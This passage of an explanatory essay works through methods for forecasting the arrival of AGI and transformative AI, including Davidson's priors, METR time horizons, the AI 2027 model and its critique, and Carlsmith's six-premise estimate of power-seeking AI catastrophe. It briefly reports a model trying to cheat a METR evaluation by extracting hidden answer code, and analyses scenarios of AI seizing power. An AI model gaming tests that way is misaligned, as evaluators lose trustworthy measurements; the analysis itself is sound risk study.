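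Davidson's central figure for computing power is nevertheless 15%. He also included some versions based on guesses about how much computation a human brain performs by adulthood and how much evolution performed in producing one. These versions raise the average mainly because half the weight in them goes to a start date so recent that there are few failures to count. He grants that they depart from the spirit of his method, since the isolated forecaster is not supposed to know what AGI might require.

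The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020. The low, central and high values of f correspond to 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 for a calendar year. The low and high columns also assume slower and faster growth, respectively, in research and computing.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
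| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### From twelve estimates to one

To get a single probability, Davidson takes a weighted average of the versions. In his central case, the versions based on calendar years, research and computing power get 30% each, and the last 10% goes to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then adjusts these weights for the failure to build AGI so far, giving less to any version under which AGI was very likely before 2020.

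The adjustment is another use of Bayes' rule. Suppose someone starts with equal weight on f = 1/10 and f = 1/100. The chance of seeing 64 failures in a row is 12% if f is 1/10 and 61% if it is 1/100, so the weights become 17% and 83%. The possibility that AGI is impossible also gains weight, because failure would then be certain. If that possibility starts at 20%, it rises to only 23% when the alternative is f = 1/300, but to 67% when the alternative is f = 1/10. Davidson finds it implausible that a few decades of failure should be such strong evidence of impossibility, and takes this as a reason to reject values of f as high as 1/10.

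His overall estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 estimate falls to 1% when he makes every choice cautiously, with f at 1/1000 and no weight on computing power, and rises to 18% when he makes every choice boldly, with f at 1/100 and most of the weight on a start in 2000.

These figures are out of date in the same way as the simpler ones. In 2021 Davidson also calculated his central estimate for a reader who was sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, and got 4.6%. AGI as he defined it did not arrive by then, so the method now gives a figure closer to 4.6% than to 8%, and another year without AGI lowers it a little further.

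All of this concerns AGI, not transformative AI, which could come earlier or later. The method is too coarse to distinguish the two events. Davidson says that the judgements behind f would probably stay the same if he defined AGI as something slightly easier or harder to achieve.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson chooses f by looking at reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the new case to base a frequency on.

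He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, and the median time from the start of the effort to success was 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, it would have a better than even chance of arriving within a century. But these are all successes, and AGI may be a more ambitious goal than most of them. His conservative estimate is therefore a 25% chance in the first 100 years, which makes f about 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in the first 50 years, which makes f about 1/50. He thinks an f below 1/3000 would be hard to justify, since it would give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central goals in a century.

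Technologies that transformed work and society form another class. Davidson assumes that there have been two of them in history, and allows for the faster pace of technology in recent times. AGI can't be more likely than at least one technology of this kind, so he concludes that f should be below 1/130. The best data are on mathematical conjectures, which have less to do with AGI. AI Impacts studied how long well-known conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson gives this class the least weight, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

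He also checks that his method would not predict too many technological revolutions. In 2020, scientists were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high f, several should arrive every decade, but he expects fewer than one every twenty years. This keeps f below about 1/100.

The next table puts these values into the formula, with calendar years as trials, a start in 1956 and one virtual success.

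| f | Basis | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 12% | 8% |
| 1/130 | technologies that transformed work (upper limit) | 8% | 5% |
| 1/170 | mathematical conjectures | 6% | 4% |
| 1/300 | ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1/3000 | ambitious technologies (lower limit) | 0.5% | 0.3% |

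Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Yet the result depends mostly on them. Changing the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/3000 changes the estimate for 2036 by a factor of 24, far more than any plausible choice of start date or virtual successes does. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method by the research organisation Epoch AI, also treats the reference classes as one of its most important parts. However, the guide mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is his result for 2036. Anyone who put 4% into the formula as f would get 15%.

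The table also shows that if f is 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. This weakens the common argument that AGI is unlikely to come soon because people have been trying for so long. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a chance of 1% or less can't base that view mainly on the failures. She would have to believe that, before anyone began, AGI looked likely to take many centuries, or that the details of today's AI are evidence against AGI by then.

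### Whether AI has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, but in AI as Normal Technology they add that it differs from other events only in degree. Past cases match a new one almost perfectly for coin tosses, well enough for car accidents, and only loosely for wars and treaties. Even an insurer has to decide which drivers are similar enough to count, and nobody can prove that the choice is correct.

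The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters, defends using loosely comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of a Greek exit from the euro. In 2015 no country had left the currency, so the event looked unique. But a forecaster could also see it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this method works for geopolitics but not that it works for extinction by AI.

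Tetlock's side has evidence from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, described in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The tournaments included over 500 questions about events that people often call unique. Tetlock's team trained volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case. Its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, and it won every year. The training was only one of several reasons for this, along with picking talented people and putting them in teams. Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) adds that other forecasters can learn the techniques of the people who do best.

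It is less clear how much of this carries over to AGI. Mellers and colleagues say that some important risks have no reference class, perhaps because they have never happened, and give the example of a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenceless. The tournaments also avoided questions like the one about 2036. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers wanted questions that would be settled quickly and that experts thought had a probability between 10% and 90%. They expect the benefit of their techniques to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but admit that nobody knows how fast. Davidson's 8% is just below the tournaments' range, and the forecasts of people who expect AGI soon are well inside it, but none of the tournament questions took ten years to settle.

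Reference classes can also mislead. In a conversation published by Edge, Tetlock says people can underestimate as well as overestimate how unusual a situation is. American officials, for example, were slow to notice the split between China and the Soviet Union because they thought of the communist countries as a single bloc. His team deliberately leans towards looking for similarities, and he acknowledges that this is risky.

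A forecaster can also abuse the method by choosing the class that gives the answer she wants. She can get a late date for AGI by comparing it with projects that took centuries, or an early one by comparing it with computing milestones that engineers reached on schedule. Such selection is harder if she uses several classes and publishes all the results, as Davidson does, so that readers can see how much they differ. When there is no close precedent, the forecasting site Metaculus advises people to make loose comparisons, including between superintelligent AI and earlier technologies, on the grounds that a weak comparison is better than none.

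For the date of AGI, that advice seems sound, because AGI is a technology that a large research field is trying to build, and there have been many of those. Extinction has no similar set of comparable cases. Even for AGI, the reference classes only narrow the prior to a range. From the end of 2026, they support starting probabilities from a fraction of 1% to about 8% if trials are measured in calendar years, and somewhat higher ones if trials are measured in research or computing power, but they don't support starting at 50%.

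### Who has to prove what

Many people feel that a claim as extraordinary as transformative AI within ten years needs extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky admits that this was his own first reaction and looks for the reasons behind it. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, so he is not a neutral judge of that report. He thinks people who call a claim too wild usually have a low prior in mind. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, a listener will think of the huge number of start-ups that became nothing like it. She may still be right, but she has to explain what makes hers different.

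The burden of proof can then be measured by how many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false, in order to get from the prior to the forecast. Karnofsky gives more than 10% to transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. AGI as Davidson defines it would be able to do that. To get from Davidson's 8% to 10%, the evidence only has to be about 1.3 times likelier if such AI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't, which is a very small burden. The burden is larger for later dates. Karnofsky gives about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, where Davidson's method gives 13% and 20%, so the evidence has to be about seven times likelier for 2060 and eight times for 2100. Karnofsky describes Davidson's probabilities as "not much lower" than his own, which is fair for 2036 but understates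 the gap for 2060 and 2100.

Much stronger evidence is needed if we start from a different prior. Karnofsky also thinks there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, largely because of AI. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future lasts as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

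This is the principle of indifference again, with centuries as the options, and it has the same weakness. Karnofsky replies that the present century is not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and people built the first programmable electronic computers less than a hundred years ago. He suggests that humanity might plausibly found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens. Even with that prior, he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong. But the prior is about how important the century is, so it is little help in estimating the chance of transformative AI by 2036 unless one believes that such AI would almost certainly make the century the most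 important of all.

Economic growth is more direct evidence about the date. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for over two hundred years, and Karnofsky thinks the AI he describes could raise that to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, one might expect growth to be picking up already, but when he wrote, it was stagnating in the richest countries. He says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. He also points out that growth has mostly been accelerating over the whole of economic history, and one projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The choice of reference class therefore matters here too, since two centuries of steady growth and ten thousand years of acceleration suggest different futures. Even the longer record points to a date after 2036, although doubling the pace of science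 would be a much smaller change than explosive growth.

Karnofsky gives less weight to the complaint that people have always thought advanced AI was imminent. A review of past forecasts found that the great optimism lasted from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts spoke of human-level AI as coming within a few decades, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The record therefore contains one period of badly mistaken forecasts about human-level AI rather than a long series of failures, which is still some reason for caution.

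The strength of evidence a forecaster needs at the end of 2026 depends on her starting probability. To go from the 2.6% that f = 1/300 gives to 50% for AGI by 2036, she needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. If she starts from Laplace's 12%, a factor of seven is enough. Sceptics also need evidence to lower their estimates. A sceptic who goes from 2.6% to 0.5% after watching the past six years of AI is claiming that what she saw was about five times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2036 as if it is.

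## Setting model parameters that nobody has measured

Davidson's isolated forecaster never learns how good AI has become. Forecasters who want to use that evidence usually build a model that extrapolates a trend to some threshold, and such a model needs inputs that nobody has measured.

A forecaster usually starts by listing the model's inputs and marking each one as measured, extrapolated from a trend or guessed. She then gives every uncertain input a distribution, which is a range of values with a probability for each. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the date when advanced AI arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which it arrives by the end of 2036 is the model's probability of arrival by then. To find out which input matters most, she does a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how far the date moves.

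These steps deal with not knowing the right input values (parameter uncertainty), but not with whether the model itself has the right form (structural uncertainty). To check the form, the modeler has to try another formula that fits the same data and see whether the answer stays about the same.

### A worked example with time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded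 at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, because METR added a warning that month that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. She assumes that AI can take over AI research once its horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings.

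The estimated doubling time for models' time horizons depends on the year the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 89 days measured from 2024 and 196 days measured from 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart.

| Doubling time | Years to a horizon of one work-year | Years to a horizon of three work-years |
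|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 196 days | 3.8 | 4.6 |

METR has since added much longer tasks, in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. If the newest models now have a horizon of one working week, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months as the press reported, models would reach a horizon of one work-year after 5.6 more doublings, in the summer of 2028. The four-month row of the table gives September 2028, so the newer figures barely change the estimate.

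The required horizon is a guess. In the model behind AI 2027, one forecaster set it at 1.5 months of work and another at ten years, for the same event. The next table covers that range and also varies the other inputs. Its central values are a current horizon of 16 hours, a doubling time of 132 days and a required horizon of about 13 months of work, which together put the required horizon 2.6 years away.

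| Input | Status | Values tried | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in May 2026 | measured | 32 hours to 8 hours | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Doubling time | extrapolated | 89 days to 196 days | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| Required horizon | guessed | 1.5 months to 10 years of work | 1.4 to 3.7 |

If she treats the last two ranges as 80% intervals and draws both inputs from lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the median is about 2.5 years, with an 80% interval of about 1.3 to 4.4 years.

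The current horizon matters least, because a twofold error in it shifts the forecast date by only one doubling time, and even a fourfold error shifts it by less than nine months. The horizon is hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

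### Why the requirement stays a guess

No data show whether one work-year or three is the right requirement, because no one has yet seen AI take over AI research.

The requirement also has to account for every difference between METR's tasks and real research. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Someone who thinks the tests overstate AI's abilities can set a higher requirement, but nobody knows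 how much higher it should be.

Another starting point is company data on real work. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents now succeed at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Success on the shorter tasks rose from 23% to 46%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours this autumn, a doubling every five or six months. At that pace the horizon would reach a work-year in four to five years, about twice as long as in the middle row of the first table. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. But it supports Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones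 people do at work.

### Changing the shape of the curve

Everything so far assumes a constant doubling time. In the next table, the starting value is 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Years to one work-year | Years to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| the same time | 2.3 | 3.4 |
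| 10% more time | 3.1 | 5.6 |

METR fits an exponential, which matched the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The past fit is therefore a much stronger reason to use the exponential for the next few doublings than for the next ten.

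### From biological anchors to AI 2027

Earlier models measured the distance to advanced AI in computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using biological reference points she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation involved in evolving the brain, roughly 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several anchors in between, then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. She based the dates on measured trends in chip prices and spending, but she used her own judgement to weight requirements that differed by a factor of 10¹⁷.

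In the model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used time horizons instead of computation to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code line by line. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) describes a superhuman coder as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

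The simpler of the project's two methods works like the example above, but uses the horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval: 2.5 to 9 months). Of the model's two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic sets the required horizon at 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland sets it at ten years. The model then adds some months for the AI to become cheap, and shortens the total because AI speeds up the research. Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

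That curve has an odd property. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T ÷ 0.1,

which is 45 months when T is 4.5. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value and whatever the requirement. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' requirements, before the adjustments for cost and faster research.

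| Curve | 1.5 months of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland changes the forecast arrival date by more than two years on the steady curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user tested the simulation by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The most common arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model drew many of its inputs at random but fixed the 10% at a single value, even though it was one of the inputs that mattered most.

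### What titotal's critique established

The project gave several reasons for the superexponential curve. One was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be only half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. titotal doubts this, since AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. Another was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but a one-off boost from a new training method could also explain that.

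In the most useful part of the critique, titotal fits six curves to roughly the same METR data, without endorsing any of them, and leaves out some early points where the story behind a curve allows it. The table gives the date when each curve reaches the two requirements.

| Curve | 1.5 months of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
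| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Mid-2026 has passed, and the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the forecasts from the two fastest curves were wrong. The dates forecast by the other curves still range from next year to never.

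The critique also found problems in the project's preferred method, which starts by forecasting when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The project fitted a curve to past scores in its write-up, but its simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The curve also needed an assumed maximum score, which the project set a third above the best human's score. If the project had set the maximum below the best human's score, the curve would have predicted that AI would never match the best humans.

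Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and gave titotal a $500 bounty, but they did not accept the main conclusion. They replied that a model whose every part could be tested against data would leave out things that matter, so some inputs have to come from judgement. They called their model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to build a better one. By then Lifland had published a revision that treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median arrival date for a superhuman coder to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. The revision still put the probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 at about 25–40%. Lifland also said that someone who ruled out the superexponential curve but accepted the rest would still get a probability above 10%.

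Other readers had mixed reactions. *The practical value of flawed models* reports having already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much.

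Both sides seem partly right. METR's simple trend has fewer inputs, but it assumes no further speed-up from AI research, which is also a guess. But even the least bad model available may not deserve much trust. When the choice of curve moves the answer from next year to never, the forecaster's credence in each curve largely determines the result, and she should report those credences with it. The project's curves also risk counting the same evidence twice. If AI already speeds up research, that could explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024, but then that growth can't also fully support a superexponential curve. Lifland regards the two effects as separate.

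The project revised its forecasts again in 2026, and Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, that brings his date forward by 1.6 doublings, or five to ten months at the doubling times in the first table. The change is modest, but it came from a revised judgement about a quantity nobody can observe. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the forecasters run sensitivity analyses on influential models like this one, and titotal did much of that work as a spare-time project.

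### Whether research gains outrun rising difficulty

In these models, fast futures come mainly from AI improving AI. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips do twice as much research. But the next doubling is harder because the easy improvements have already been made. If it needs 1.8 times as much work as the last one, it takes 10% less time and progress accelerates, but if it needs 2.2 times as much, it takes 10% more time and progress slows down. A small change in this multiplier, which no one knows well, therefore determines whether progress accelerates or slows.

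Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend this to the present situation, in which people still do much of the research. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. It would do so if

(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research effort by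 more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

They say there is almost no evidence on how much one point adds. As a rough check, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% a point. On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

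The conclusion depends on which published estimates one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, from 2.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows what the same formula gives for each estimate if research effort still grows threefold. A loop strength above 1 means acceleration sustains itself.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per point | Loop strength if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Loop strength if twice as productive |
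|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Tenfold growth and a fourfold productivity gain reverse the conclusion. If research effort has also been growing tenfold a year, the return to research is 1 again and the original conclusion holds. Effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year lately. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

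The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. A team that can do the same work with 60% of its people is about 1.7 times as productive per person, so this answer also implies a gain well below four. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would just reach the 15% threshold. But METR dismissed those answers as very weak evidence, and newer models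 have improved by more than 16 points, which lowers the speedup per point.

In a 2026 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, because the result depends on which published growth rate is used in the calculation.

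### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI researchers have to run experiments, and in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to work other than final training runs. If AI supplies much more labour but the chips stay the same, the effect depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten, and labour and computing power start out equally important.

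| How well labour replaces computing power | Research output |
|---|---|
| perfectly | 5.5 times |
| moderately (each keeps a constant share of costs) | 3.2 times |
| poorly | 1.8 times |
| not at all | no change |

In the "poorly" row, output can never more than double, no matter how much labour AI adds, whereas in the top two rows it can grow without limit. A forecaster who uses the wrong row can therefore be wrong about whether explosive progress is possible, even if all her other inputs are right.

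In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on the staff and computing power of leading AI companies to test whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline version, it readily could. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive, they found that research needed both. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Computing power could also block the loop of AI improving AI if better algorithms help mostly in very large training runs, as some evidence suggests. In the extreme case, AI could invent much better algorithms that do little until companies build the data centres to use them.

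METR's study of Anthropic bears on this only indirectly. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent speed-up, and it attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae. So a shortage of chips has not stopped AI from speeding up research so far. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and nobody has seen what happens when that growth stops. METR would also need a second measurement, on better models, to tell whether the loop sustains itself.

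Before these results, forecasts of the feedback were cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform science. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that most useful work needs. AI could improve quickly in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, and only slowly elsewhere. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

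### What the models say about 2036

The most debated inputs matter surprisingly little for the question about 2036. A horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would double almost twenty times by the end of 2036 even if each doubling took 196 days. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% longer than the last, the horizon would still reach about 16 work-years by then, well above both Kokotajlo's requirement and Lifland's.

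A forecaster who uses this model and still doubts transformative AI by 2036 therefore needs a different reason. She might expect growth to stop early, as on titotal's last curve, or think that AI could complete software tasks that take people many years without doubling the pace of science. If she gives an 80% chance that growth continues to tasks of that length, and a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 if it does, her forecast is 40%, plus any chance she gives to transformative AI arriving without long horizons. Lowering the 50% to 10% reduces the 40% to 8%. METR's data provide some evidence about the 80%, though they can't settle it. They provide almost none about the second probability, because METR measures software tasks and the question is about science as a whole.

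## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The 40% in the last calculation is the product of the probabilities of two steps, but forecasters often split a scenario into more. Each step is easier to think about than the whole scenario, and people who disagree about the result can find the step where their estimates differ.

For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

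The rule holds whether or not the steps influence each other, but only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For C, the forecaster has to imagine a world where A and B have already happened and estimate how likely C is in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe in which, by 2070, people have permanently lost power to AI systems they no longer control. The report considers systems, labelled "strategic AI" in the table, that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

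| Premise | Probability if the premises above it hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Strategic AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than strategic AI that would, but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some strategic AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
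| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. He puts only 40% on the total loss of power, for instance, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He does not defend the 65% at the top, which is his own forecast of AI progress, and invites readers to replace it. Someone who is sure that strategic AI will exist by 2070 gets 7.9% from the same table.

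In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the premises about difficulty, damage and loss of power would have been enough, since it raises the result from 5% to 12%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

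### Whether long chains understate the risk

Many readers thought 5% was too low and blamed the method. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the work, objected that 5% means being 95% sure that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which "seems like an awful lot of confidence". The commenter suspected the multiple stage fallacy, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for making an event look improbable by cutting it into many stages.

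Multiplying the steps could give too low a probability for several reasons. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are. By the time AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, company testing, regulation and the response to earlier accidents must all have failed, so the odds of regaining control are worse than they look today. People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than about 53% from six steps, or about 28% from twelve. And the catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps. For example, a laboratory might build strategic AI out of curiosity, without the strong incentive that the scenario assumes.

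Carlsmith lists all three problems himself. He replies that a forecaster who doesn't split up a claim can easily overlook how many things it requires, and that some events do require many things. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Another commenter, who forecasts geopolitical events, defended the method from experience, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that working through the steps usually lowers the estimate.

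It is hard to tell from outside whether Carlsmith fell into the first two traps. The missing routes are easier to deal with, since a forecaster can estimate the probability of each one separately and add it to the total, provided that no two of them can happen together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with a tree. One path to catastrophe is a takeover by AI whose aims conflict with human welfare, and another is a takeover by AI whose aims are compatible with it. Suppose a takeover has a 25% chance, the aims conflict in 40% of takeovers, and catastrophe always follows when they do. That path contributes 10 percentage points. If catastrophe also follows in a fifth of the other takeovers, the second path adds 3 points, for a total of 13%.

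In the report, Carlsmith added only a percentage point or two for routes outside his chain. In the forum discussion, he wrote that he didn't think these routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would have been about 10% even before he revised it.

### When the steps themselves are uncertain

A forecaster may also be unsure what probability to give each step. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three probabilities vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations.

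| Steps with a true probability of 90% | Share of cases | Probability of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 0.1% |
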